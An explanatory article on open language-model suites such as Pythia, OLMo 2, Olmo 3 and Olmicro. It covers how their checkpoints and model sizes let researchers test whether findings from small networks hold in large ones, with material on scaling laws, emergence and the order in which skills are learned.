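# Model Suites Across Size and Training Time: How Open Language Models Connect Small Networks to Large Ones

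## Model size, training time and what changes along them

A model suite is a family of language models that one team trains at several sizes with a common recipe, and usually publishes with copies saved during training. The best known is Pythia, from the open research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes of network on the same text in the same order and saved 154 copies of each along the way. Researchers use suites to study how language models change with size and training, and above all to check whether what they find in a small network also holds in a large one.

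Large networks are hard to experiment on, mostly because of cost. A network's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, counted in millions (M) or billions (B). In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked with models as small as 4M parameters, each of which trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU), so they could try 256 different training settings at each size. By contrast, the main phase of pretraining for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then another 35 days on 1,024, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to nearly $2 million, which is too expensive to repeat 256 times to check whether a result was a fluke. The leading companies spend far more. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu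 (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of released models in 2024, out of roughly $5 billion on research computing.

Large networks are also harder to analyze. To establish that a component does a particular job, a researcher can disable it and see what the model can no longer do, or work out step by step what it computes. Both methods become more laborious as the number of components grows. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argued that one kind of component, the induction head, accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The researchers had both kinds of direct evidence for small, simplified models. For large models, they said they relied mainly on correlations, which might have other explanations.

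Much of what we know about the internals of language models comes from tiny ones. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) points out that researchers first described several of the field's standard mechanisms in models of 1M to 10M parameters, and suggests that models this small may behave as a different kind of system, not as smaller versions of large ones. If that is right, a finding from a small network is only a hypothesis about large networks until someone tests it at larger sizes.

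### How a language model trains

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might put 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the" and 0.08 on "that". Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". These losses are averaged over a lot of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and one can read it as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among.

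At each training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the network, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss on that batch, and moves all the parameters a little in those directions. Pythia's batch holds 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, a little over 2M tokens, so each model has read about 300B tokens after 143,000 steps. Developers call this stage pretraining. Post-training comes later and turns the resulting model into an assistant or reasoner. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters at one step.

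The learning rate affects how far the parameters move at each step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose before training. In Pythia it rises over the first 1,430 steps, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), and then declines along a smooth curve. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) puts the decline at a few percent at most over any thousand steps. Neighbouring checkpoints therefore differ in little except the text the model read in between, while distant ones also differ in learning rate.

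Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the network draws information from when it processes the current one. The 70M Pythia model has 6 layers of 8 heads, 48 in total, and the 12B model has 36 layers of 40, or 1,440. Researchers can identify what some heads do. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Marta Okafor", a second "Marta" raises the probability of "Okafor". A circuit is a group of components that together account for a model's behaviour on one task.

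### The grid of sizes and checkpoints

The checkpoints in a suite form a grid, with model size on one axis and the number of tokens seen on the other. Pythia's grid has 8 × 154 = 1,232 cells. A researcher can compare sizes at a fixed training step, or follow a model of one size through training. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested all eight Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints, with the number of tokens roughly doubling from one to the next. They fitted the accuracy in those 64 cells to size, tokens, and the interaction between them. The interaction term measures whether further training affects large models differently from small ones, so estimating it requires varying both size and training. On one version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models prefer facts to popular misconceptions, accuracy fell with both size and training, and it fell faster with training in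 the larger models.

A single finished model doesn't show how anything changes with size or training time. Its checkpoints show when something happened during training, but not whether it would happen at another size. Comparing finished models from different makers doesn't isolate the effect of size, because too much else varies. *Learning to Read Out*, a 2026 study of how models come to turn their internal state into next-token predictions, uses Pythia for its comparisons across size and OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, only as a separate check. It explains that the two differ in architecture, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), data, optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) and learning-rate schedule. Any gap between a Pythia model and an OLMo-2 model could come from one of these differences or from size, and testing the finished models can't separate these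 causes.

Even with the recipe held constant, a suite has to vary size and training length separately, because comparing models at only one training length can miss the effect of size. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained 1B and 4B models on several different numbers of pretraining tokens, gave them all the same later training, and scored them on mathematics problems by a majority vote over sixteen attempts. After 80B tokens of pretraining, the 1B model scored 14.1% and the 4B model 13.2%. After 160B tokens, the 1B model scored 14.2% and the 4B model 26.4%.

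A checkpoint from the middle of a training run is not equivalent to a model whose training was planned to end at that point. Qi and colleagues took checkpoints at 20B and 40B tokens from a run planned for 160B, and compared them with models whose whole schedule was 20B or 40B tokens. At 40B the two were almost equal on ordinary multiple-choice tests (49.1% against 49.4%). But after identical fine-tuning, the checkpoint solved 9.4% of the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark at least once in sixteen tries, while the complete run solved 18.0%. Scores this low make the exact ratio unreliable, though the complete run came out ahead in all ten comparisons. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the learning rate, which had not yet come down at the checkpoint. Comparing two model sizes at the same step of the same schedule largely avoids this problem, but it remains when a mid-run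 checkpoint is compared with another developer's finished model.

Pythia's model names are based on the total number of parameters, including the embeddings, the table that stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This table makes up a large share of the smallest models, and "70M" has fewer than 19M parameters outside it. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving embeddings out of the count for most analyses. By that count, the largest model is about 600 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 170 times going by the names. Each combination of size and training time normally comes from just one training run, and Michaelov and Bergen warn that an individual model may have quirks that another model of the same size would lack.

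### What can happen to an effect along the grid

A behaviour, internal mechanism or weakness found in a small model can persist or vanish at larger sizes or later checkpoints. It can also change in cause or direction while researchers still call it by the same name. Other effects appear only past a certain size or amount of training.

An effect persists when it takes the same form across the range of model sizes. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small transformers, from 405 thousand to 151 million parameters, on simple tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplying. Early in training, the networks' internal representations, the lists of numbers they compute for each token, collapsed until they varied in only a few independent ways, and then spread out again. Billa found the same collapse and recovery in Pythia models of up to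 2.8 billion parameters. The change came clearly before the new ability, and so could serve as an early warning of it, only when the task was hard for a model of that size.

Other effects appear only in larger models or later in training. Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions in Pythia came to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text, but only after step 65,000 and only in models of 2.8B parameters or more. Size and training time can also partly substitute for each other, so an effect missing at one size and step may still appear with more training. In Billa's experiments, a 405K-parameter model needed 16,000 steps to learn the hardest version of modular arithmetic (sums that keep only the remainder after division), while an 85M-parameter model needed 6,000.

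Some properties of models fade or disappear as the models grow or train longer. Lourie and colleagues drew training settings at random and counted how many came close to the best loss they could reach. At 4M parameters 7.9% did, and at 134M 28.1% did. Small models are extremely sensitive to their training settings, and this sensitivity fades as models grow. Models can also lose abilities during training. One of Michaelov and Bergen's tasks asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included. Pythia 12B was among the best models at this task partway through training and then got worse. Researchers call a decline in performance with model size or training time inverse scaling.

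An ability can appear in models of every size while the mechanism behind it changes. One example is in-context learning, which Jurafsky and Martin define as improvement that comes from the prompt, such as a few worked examples, with no change to the parameters. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 models to see which ones this ability depends on. In the smallest model, with 70M parameters, induction heads mattered about as much as "function vector" heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task that the examples demonstrate. In models above 1B parameters, disabling function vector heads still did serious damage, but disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling heads at random, provided the experimenters spared the heads that did both jobs. A benchmark would have shown in-context learning at every size,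 but not that the explanation from the small model had stopped applying.

The direction of a trend across model sizes can also mislead, because it may depend on the prompt. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to favour a word merely because it has just occurred in the prompt. The paper measured how much the prompt raised the word's logit, the raw score from which a model computes a probability. Across Cerebras-GPT, a suite running from 111M to 13B parameters, the boost from a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random, unrelated word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Pythia showed the same pattern.

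### Scaling laws and emergence

Loss is the quantity that behaves most regularly on the grid. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives loss as a smooth function of model size and amount of training data. The usual form, as Lourie and colleagues present it, is

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

where p is the number of parameters, d the number of training tokens, and the Greek letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. The first constant, ε, is a floor that the loss approaches and never crosses. The other two terms are the penalties for too small a network and for too little data, and each shrinks steadily as its quantity grows. The computation a run needs is proportional to p times d, so a fixed budget forces a choice between the two. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the best choice raises both about equally, which means that four times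 the computation should buy twice the parameters and twice the data. Their result is commonly quoted as about 20 tokens per parameter. Pythia gives every size the same 300B tokens, which works out at 25 per parameter for the 12B model and more than 4,000 for the 70M one. At the end of training, then, its smallest and largest models have had equal amounts of text and very unequal amounts of training for their size.

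A scaling law describes average prediction error and does not guarantee that performance on any particular task will follow a similar pattern. Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Emergence is one kind of irregularity, in which a capability is absent at smaller sizes or earlier checkpoints and then appears abruptly. On the grid, it looks like a sharp border between cells where the model fails the task and cells where it succeeds, even though the loss falls smoothly across that region. Researchers dispute how much of the sharpness comes from the way they score the task.

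## The open model suites and what each holds constant

How sudden a change looks also depends on how often the developers saved a checkpoint, or copy, of the model. If a suite has one checkpoint at step 0 and the next at step 40,000, all the changes in between look like a single jump. Public suites differ widely in how often they saved checkpoints and in how much else varies with model size, and Pythia is still the most tightly controlled of them.

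### Pythia

All eight original Pythia models were trained on the same 300B tokens in the same order over 143,000 steps. The text comes from the Pile, a public collection of English writing from 22 sources. EleutherAI publishes a tool that rebuilds the exact contents of every batch. If a model changes between steps 5,000 and 6,000, a researcher can therefore list every passage it was trained on in between and check how the other seven models changed over the same passages.

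Of the 154 checkpoints, one is the untrained network at step 0, ten fall at the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and 143 fall at every thousandth step from 1,000 to the end. By step 1,000 a model has trained on about 2.1B tokens, or 0.7% of its training text. The early checkpoints matter because models change a good deal in this period. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured when models begin to favour correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In Pythia the preference usually started to grow by 100M tokens, or about step 48. Six of the trained checkpoints are from before then.

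EleutherAI also trained every size on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. This version holds about 207B tokens, so the models go through it roughly one and a half times, starting the second pass near step 98,700. Researchers can compare copies of a model saved just before and just after the text starts to repeat. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from removing the duplicates and no sign that the second pass hurt benchmark scores. The original Pile has 334B tokens, and the standard models stop before reading all of it, so checking whether one of them saw a particular document requires the batch tool as well as the dataset.

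The table below gives the sizes, including two that EleutherAI added later. Width is how many numbers the network carries for each token.

| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M (added) | 1.2M | 6 | 128 | 4 | 0.001 |
| 31M (added) | 4.7M | 6 | 256 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 70M | 18.9M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 160M | 85.1M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 0.0006 |
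| 410M | 302M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.0003 |
| 1B | 806M | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 1.4B | 1.21B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 0.0002 |
| 2.8B | 2.52B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 6.44B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 11.3B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 0.00012 |

The learning rate falls more than eightfold from the smallest models to the largest. Larger networks usually need a lower rate, so a single rate would have worked badly for some sizes. This means that the 70M and 12B models at the same training step differ in learning rate as well as size.

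The shape of the network also changes unevenly. From 14M to 70M, the depth stays at six layers and nearly all the growth is in width. From 1B to 1.4B, the width stays fixed while the number of layers and heads increases. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers and the same number of heads. If an effect depends on depth, a plot against parameter count will show it rising, stalling and even reversing along the suite, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise.

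The 1B model is the worst case. It has 16 layers where the 410M model has 24, and half as many heads in each, for a total of 128 heads against 384 in the 410M model and 144 in the 160M one. A study that counts heads of a certain kind at each size will find a dip at 1B for this reason alone. EleutherAI also trained the 1B model in a different number format. The other models used fp16, which saves memory and time by storing each number in 16 bits instead of the 32 used in full precision, but cannot represent values above about 65,500. When EleutherAI tried fp16 on the 1B model, the loss spiked late in training and the run could not continue as planned, according to the project's documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. EleutherAI switched that model to bf16, another 16-bit format, which keeps fewer digits but covers a far wider range. The narrow range of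 fp16 can also cause trouble in a finished model, and a user can rule this out by running the model at full precision, which takes twice the memory. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* processes the 1B checkpoints like the others but leaves them out of every comparison across sizes.

Pythia uses the same batch size for every model, which is unusual. For models under 1B parameters, its 2M tokens per step was four to eight times the normal batch. The accepted view was that small models would not train properly on batches that large, but Biderman and colleagues did not see this problem. They also gave every model a layer design that other researchers had found hurt networks below 6B parameters, because they cared more about consistency than about the best score at each size. Pythia's models still performed as well as models of the same size from OPT, a suite from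 Meta. This doesn't show that the settings were the best for each size, which matters when researchers use the small models to predict how the large ones will behave.

A changelog copied on Ecosyste.ms dates Pythia's 14M and 31M models to November 2023. According to EleutherAI's model card *Pythia-14M-deduped*, interpretability researchers had asked for a smaller model with the same training setup. The 14M model has the same checkpoint schedule as the larger ones. It was trained on the deduplicated text, so it is best compared with the deduplicated versions of the larger sizes. It has only 1.2M parameters outside the embeddings, and adding it widens the suite's range of non-embedding parameters from about 600-fold to about 9,500-fold. EleutherAI has since retrained some of the smaller sizes with other random seeds. Other groups have trained tiny models on simplified stories, from which a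 network of this size can learn to write coherent text.

### OLMo, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) builds its Olmo models to compete with other open models and publishes the whole process behind them. It released the first OLMo in 2024 with the training data, code, logs and more than 500 checkpoints per model, one every 1,000 training steps, according to Ai2's *Open Language Model*.

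OLMo 2 has four sizes. The 7B and 13B models came out in November 2024, and the 1B and 32B models followed in 2025. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* presents the 32B model as the same recipe scaled up. The amount of training text is not the same at every size. In the main stage of pretraining, the 1B and 7B models trained on about 4 trillion (T) tokens and the 13B model on 5T, while the 32B model trained on up to 6T in all. The batch also grows, from 2.1M tokens per step at 1B to 4.2M at 7B and 8.4M at 13B. Unlike in Pythia, then, the same step number corresponds to different amounts of text at different sizes. At step 100,000, the 1B model has trained on 210B tokens and the 13B model on 839B.

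Researchers can get round this by matching tokens. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) does so for Olmo 3, which has a 7B and a 32B model. Each step of the 32B model covers twice as much text, so the paper pairs step 1,000 of the 32B model with step 2,000 of the 7B model, at about 8.4B tokens each, and step 60,000 with step 119,000, at about 500B. The full runs differ slightly in length, at about 5.9T tokens for the 7B model and 5.5T for the 32B, calculated from the step counts. Matching by tokens also leaves the 7B model with twice as many updates as the 32B model, whichever checkpoints are compared.

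Pythia models are trained in a single stage, with the learning rate declining along one curve. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 follow the main stage with mid-training, a much shorter stage on selected high-quality text that also brings the learning rate down to zero. Olmo 3 then adds a stage that teaches the model to handle longer inputs. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) sampled 30 of the 267 checkpoints that Ai2 published for one of its models, half from each of its two stages, and compared how they represent meaning internally. These representations differed between checkpoints while the learning rate was high and converged as it fell to zero. Some of the apparent learning late in such a run may therefore be the model settling down as its updates shrink. For OLMo 2 1B, Ai2 ran mid-training three times on 50B tokens in different orders and released the last checkpoint of one run as the final model.

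The Olmo releases also cover post-training, which Pythia lacks. *Represented but misread* (2026) followed a change through four stages of OLMo 2 7B, from the pretrained model to the model after training on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Post-training of Olmo 3 7B splits into three lines. One leads to a model that reasons at length, another leads to a conversational assistant, and the third applies reinforcement learning to the pretrained model without any example answers. Since all three start from the same parameters, a difference between them has to come from post-training. Apertus, another fully open family, includes similar stage-by-stage copies of an 8B model.

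Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested Ai2's claim to have published everything needed to reproduce Olmo 3 7B. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, they retrained the model from scratch on Google's chips with different software, repeating both the main stage and mid-training. Their model matched the original on held-out measures and on the loss curve. Few academic groups could afford to repeat this, but the result means that the released data and configurations are complete enough for another team to use. Experiments that retrain a model with one thing changed depend on this.

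### Gaps in the early checkpoints

The Olmo releases have fewer checkpoints from the very start of training. The first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B comes at about step 150, with a handful more at irregular steps before 1,000. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* describes checkpoints of the 1B model for every 1,000 steps of the first 37,000, or roughly the first 78B tokens, which Ai2 generated after the original training had finished. Olmo 3 has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, by which point the 7B model has already trained on 4.2B tokens. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues saw the same later phases in Olmo 3 as in Pythia, but could not tell when its sensitivity to word forms began, because it was already present at the first trained checkpoint.

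*Learning to Read Out* lists the alternatives in more detail than most papers. It ruled out nine releases because it required several checkpoints from around step 1,000, when the part of the model that produces next-token scores changes fastest. SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face, has one checkpoint every 40,000 steps, or about every 94B tokens, which is almost a third of a Pythia model's total training. The first checkpoint of OpenLLaMA's 3B preview is at step 2,500, and TinyLlama's is at step 5,000.

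Some of the rejections had more to do with convenience than with missing data. Amber, a 7B model from the open research project LLM360, has 360 checkpoints, numbered by position instead of by training step. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), however, used them along with those of Crystal, another 7B LLM360 model. Amber's training text is mostly natural language and Crystal's has far more code, so researchers can study the effect of training data at a fixed model size, though the two recipes also differ in other ways.

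The table compares the main suites. It includes Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026.

| Suite | Sizes | Training text | Do all sizes read the same text at the same step? | First checkpoint and spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B (eight), plus 14M and 31M | The Pile, English; 300B tokens | Yes | Step 0, powers of two to 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Mostly web text; 4T to 6T tokens | No, batches grow with size | 7B: about step 150, irregular to 1,000, then about every 1,000 |
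| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Dolma 3, web and academic text; up to 5.9T tokens | No, the 32B batch is twice as large | Step 0, then from step 1,000, about every 1,000 |
| Olmicro | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | 423B to 5.07T tokens in the main stage | No, total text grows with size | Mostly every 1,000 steps |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111M to 13B (seven) | The Pile; about 20 tokens per parameter | No, total text grows with size | No documented early schedule |
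| BLOOM | 560M to 176B | ROOTS, multilingual | None documented | As few as 8 copies at some sizes |
| LLM360 Amber | 7B | Mostly natural language | One size only | 360 copies, numbered by position |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | Multilingual; 11.2T tokens | One size only | Every 40,000 steps (94B tokens) |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | Web text and code | One size only | Step 5,000 (10B tokens) |

BLOOM, which a large international collaboration trained on dozens of languages, has a more serious defect. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined 40 of its intermediate checkpoints and found that 10 of them formed pairs of byte-for-byte duplicates labeled as different steps. Nobody outside the project can tell which label in a pair is right, so the study excluded both copies. Anyone who used a pair without checking would measure no change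 between two widely separated steps and might report a plateau.

A late first checkpoint can also make a result hard to interpret. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) studied how models first expand and then compress the information they hold about their input. OLMo 2 showed both phases, and so did SmolLM2 1.7B, an earlier Hugging Face model, though less completely. The two smaller SmolLM2 models barely showed any compression. Either small networks don't compress in this way, or these two had done part of it before their first checkpoint, since SmolLM2's checkpoints start much later than OLMo 2's. The paper raises the second possibility, but the released checkpoints can't show which explanation is right.

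### Control or currency

Pythia's models are weak, despite the suite's advantages. The largest scores at about chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and solves under 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, according to *Olmicro* (2026), a summary of Ai2's technical report on the suite of that name. A suite can't show when an ability appears if none of its models acquire it. Many studies leave out the smaller Pythia models for this reason. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* excluded everything below 410M because performance was so poor, which left only a 37-fold range of sizes.

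Researchers have dealt with this by using two families, though they differ on which should come first. *Learning to Read Out* relies mainly on Pythia, with OLMo 2 in support. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses OLMo 2 7B as its main model, arguing that no better open model under 10B has enough checkpoints, and checks its results on Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B. Either order is defensible. Agreement between two families trained so differently is decent evidence that a result doesn't depend on the details of one training recipe.

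It is hard to build a better suite from the small models that companies release, because they seldom come with checkpoints or training data. Some, including Google's small Gemma 3 models and Meta's small Llama 3.2 models, were also trained partly to imitate a larger model, so a comparison across sizes mixes the effect of size with the influence of the larger model. Fully open models that perform well, such as Olmo 3 and Apertus, start at around 7B parameters, so experiments on them take a lot of compute.

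Olmicro is an attempt to fill this gap. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation of models. The suite has five model sizes from 275M to 2.7B, all trained with the same three-stage recipe, and 1,707 checkpoints. The main stage for the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight current GPUs, while training the largest takes about a week on sixteen such machines. Between stages, the learning rate falls to zero and the next stage begins with a fresh optimizer, whereas Olmo 3 carries over the optimizer's state. A researcher can therefore start a new mid-training run from any main-stage checkpoint under the same conditions as Ai2's own.

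Pythia trains every model on the same amount of text, whereas Olmicro increases the amount with model size so that its models are about equally trained for their size. Ai2 gave each Olmicro model 2,000 tokens for every parameter outside the embeddings, about a hundred times what Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends. In the main stage, the smallest model was trained on 423B tokens and the largest on 5.07T. Cerebras-GPT also scales text with model size, at 20 tokens per parameter, so its 13B model was trained on more than a hundred times as much text as its 111M model.

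Neither arrangement isolates size completely. If the larger Olmicro models are more accurate on obscure facts, the cause may be their size or the extra 4.6T training tokens. Intermediate checkpoints allow a partial correction in either direction. For example, the finished Pythia 12B was trained on about 26 tokens per non-embedding parameter, and the 1.4B model reaches that ratio at about step 15,000, so researchers can compare those two checkpoints. But the learning rate is still high for the 1.4B model at step 15,000 and not for the finished 12B model, a problem that Qi and colleagues' experiments brought out.

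Olmicro also covers a narrow range of sizes, about 12-fold by parameters outside the embeddings, partly because Ai2 had only about 6T tokens of text. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 3B parameters. The architecture may matter even more for research on internal mechanisms. Four of every five layers are recurrent, meaning they carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text so far instead of looking back at individual tokens. The fifth is an ordinary attention layer, so the 275M model has only two attention layers and the 2.7B model has six. Many of the findings from Pythia concern particular attention heads, and a network with so few attention layers may do the same work in some other way.

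Open models will probably move further from Pythia's design. In *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, Wiggers (2026) describes new Ai2 software for training mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, and calls the software one of the core systems behind the next Olmo generation. These models have two sizes, the number of parameters they store and the number they use on each token, so anyone building a suite that varies one will have to decide how to set the other.

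## Behaviour measured across sizes and checkpoints

The easiest way to use a suite is to run the same test on many of its checkpoints and compare the scores, which requires no training. A researcher picks several sizes and training steps, runs the same prompts through each chosen checkpoint, and plots one curve per size. If the curve stays flat for the 70M model but rises for the 12B model after 100B tokens, the researcher knows which model changed and when in training it happened.

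The scoring rule strongly affects the curve. Some tests compare the probabilities a model gives to a right and a wrong continuation, which works even on a tiny network that cannot follow an instruction. In others, the model writes an answer and only exact matches count, so a weak model scores zero even if its answer is close. An ability can therefore seem to appear late in small models merely because the test requires a complete answer.

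Measuring a behaviour across model sizes and checkpoints can show that it changed, and roughly when and at which sizes, but not why. Between two checkpoints, a model has read new text, improved at many other things and usually trained at a falling learning rate, and any of these could explain the change. To find the cause, researchers have to look inside the network or repeat part of the training with one thing changed.

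### Phases of word prediction

The broadest evidence for an effect that persists across model sizes comes from comparing language models to simple word counts. An n-gram probability is the chance of a word given the few words before it, estimated by counting sequences in a corpus. A 5-gram probability uses the four preceding words, and a unigram probability is the word's overall frequency.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested how much of a model's behaviour such counts can explain. They took about 78,000 words in context from web sentences that appear in neither of the models' training corpora, and recorded the log-probability each model gave to each word. They then fitted a linear regression to predict this log-probability from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity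 in meaning to the preceding words.

They did this for 1,418 combinations of model, random seed and checkpoint. Most came from Pythia models with 14M to 12B parameters. Others came from GPT-2-style models with 117M and 345M parameters, trained on a different corpus, OpenWebText. They also trained 18 small models themselves, six with Pythia's transformer architecture and six each with the recurrent architectures Mamba and RWKV.

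All of these models went through the same three phases. At first their predictions increasingly followed word frequency. Then the weight on frequency fell while the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off. When reliance on frequency peaked, the three predictors explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. After the first 32 steps (64 and 128 for the two smallest Pythia models), the predictors always explained at least half of the variance, even in the 12B model. Architecture made little difference. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities of the transformer, Mamba and RWKV models correlated at 0.93 or more.

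The phases differ with model size. Small models keep relying on raw frequency, while large ones move further towards longer sequences. The share of behaviour that the three predictors explain also falls furthest in the largest Pythia models, at the stage when those models start to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. A 14M model is therefore useful for studying how networks learn word statistics, but less useful for studying what the 12B model does beyond that.

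The timing of the phases also differs between model families. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the two GPT-2 sizes showed the reverse. The families still differ when training is measured in tokens instead of steps. The OpenWebText models trained on about 0.5M tokens per step, a quarter of Pythia's batch, and still generally reached each phase in fewer steps.

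Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction itself may make every model follow this path. Their results fit that idea, but all the training text was English, and the Mamba and RWKV models were small (130M and 169M parameters) and trained on about 2B tokens. Larger models with those architectures, or longer training runs, could still follow a different path.

A narrower test of grammar gave similar results. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that the preference for correct word forms begins to grow by about 100M tokens. In Pythia it levelled off between 1B and 10B tokens, and by the end of training the models favoured the correct form by a factor of roughly 30 to 35. Olmo 3 7B ended in the same range.

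They also concluded that models learn word forms before word meanings, because the models' representations of the test words kept changing until after 100B tokens in Pythia. This comparison is weaker because they measured the change as similarity to the final checkpoint, which must peak at the end of training whatever the model has learned. The falling learning rate also slows any movement late in a run. The two measurements would probably finish in this order even if the model had learned form and meaning together.

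### The order in which skills arrive

If models learn word statistics in a fixed order, they might learn more complicated skills in a fixed order too. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* calls this the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that skills appear during pretraining in a stable order that is similar across models, and that a skill built from simpler ones appears no earlier than they do.

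The researchers wrote 91 short tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. A simple task might be to change "run" to "running", and the matching composite task would be to change it to "RUNNING". They scored exact matches at about 20 checkpoints per model, spread over the first trillion tokens if the run was that long. The models were OLMo 2 at 1B, 7B and 13B, Olmo 3 7B, the two 7B LLM360 models Amber and Crystal, and Pythia at 410M, 1.4B and 12B. The main comparison also includes Pythia 2.8B, for a total of 10 models and 45 pairs.

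For each model and task, they recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%. They then compared the order in which the models learned the tasks, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two models have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. All the models learned copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to early. Changing between upper and lower case came next, followed by word forms, translation, and finally many harder and composite tasks.

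The individual pairs show how much size matters to this agreement.

| Pair of models | Rank correlation of the order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.92 |
| Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B | 0.88 |
| Amber 7B and Crystal 7B | 0.87 |
| Pythia 410M and Pythia 12B | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.72 |
| Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 13B | 0.64 |

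Models of similar size tend to learn in a similar order, and the agreement weakens as the gap in size grows. The order in which OLMo 2 1B learns is closer to that of Pythia 1.4B, which another laboratory trained on different text, than to that of the 13B model in its own family. Agreement is still well above chance at a 30-fold gap in size, so a small model is a usable but imperfect guide to the order in which a large one learns.

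The prediction about composite skills was less accurate. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3, and all three of the latter involved giving a word's first letter.

The agreement across models also depends on how one defines a skill's arrival. The researchers tried a relative threshold, which counts a skill as having arrived when the model reaches a set fraction of its own best score. The mean correlation then dropped to 0.53 with the threshold at half of the best score and 0.50 at four fifths. The correlation between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B fell to about 0.08. The researchers argue that a relative threshold misleads because a weak model can reach half of a very poor best score early without being able to do the task.

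The fixed threshold also has a weakness. It puts all the tasks a model never masters into a single bin at the end of that model's learning order. If two models both fail the hardest tasks, their orders match on those tasks even though neither model learned them. Some of the 0.81 therefore probably reflects which tasks are hard rather than when the models learned them.

The spacing of the checkpoints also limits the result. With one checkpoint per 20B tokens, the study cannot show the order in which skills appear before the first checkpoint. In Pythia, the preference for correct word forms has already levelled off by then.

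### Effects that appear only at larger sizes

Biderman and colleagues found a link between accuracy and term frequency only in models with 2.8B parameters or more, and only after step 65,000 (45% of the run). This is an early example of an effect that small models lack.

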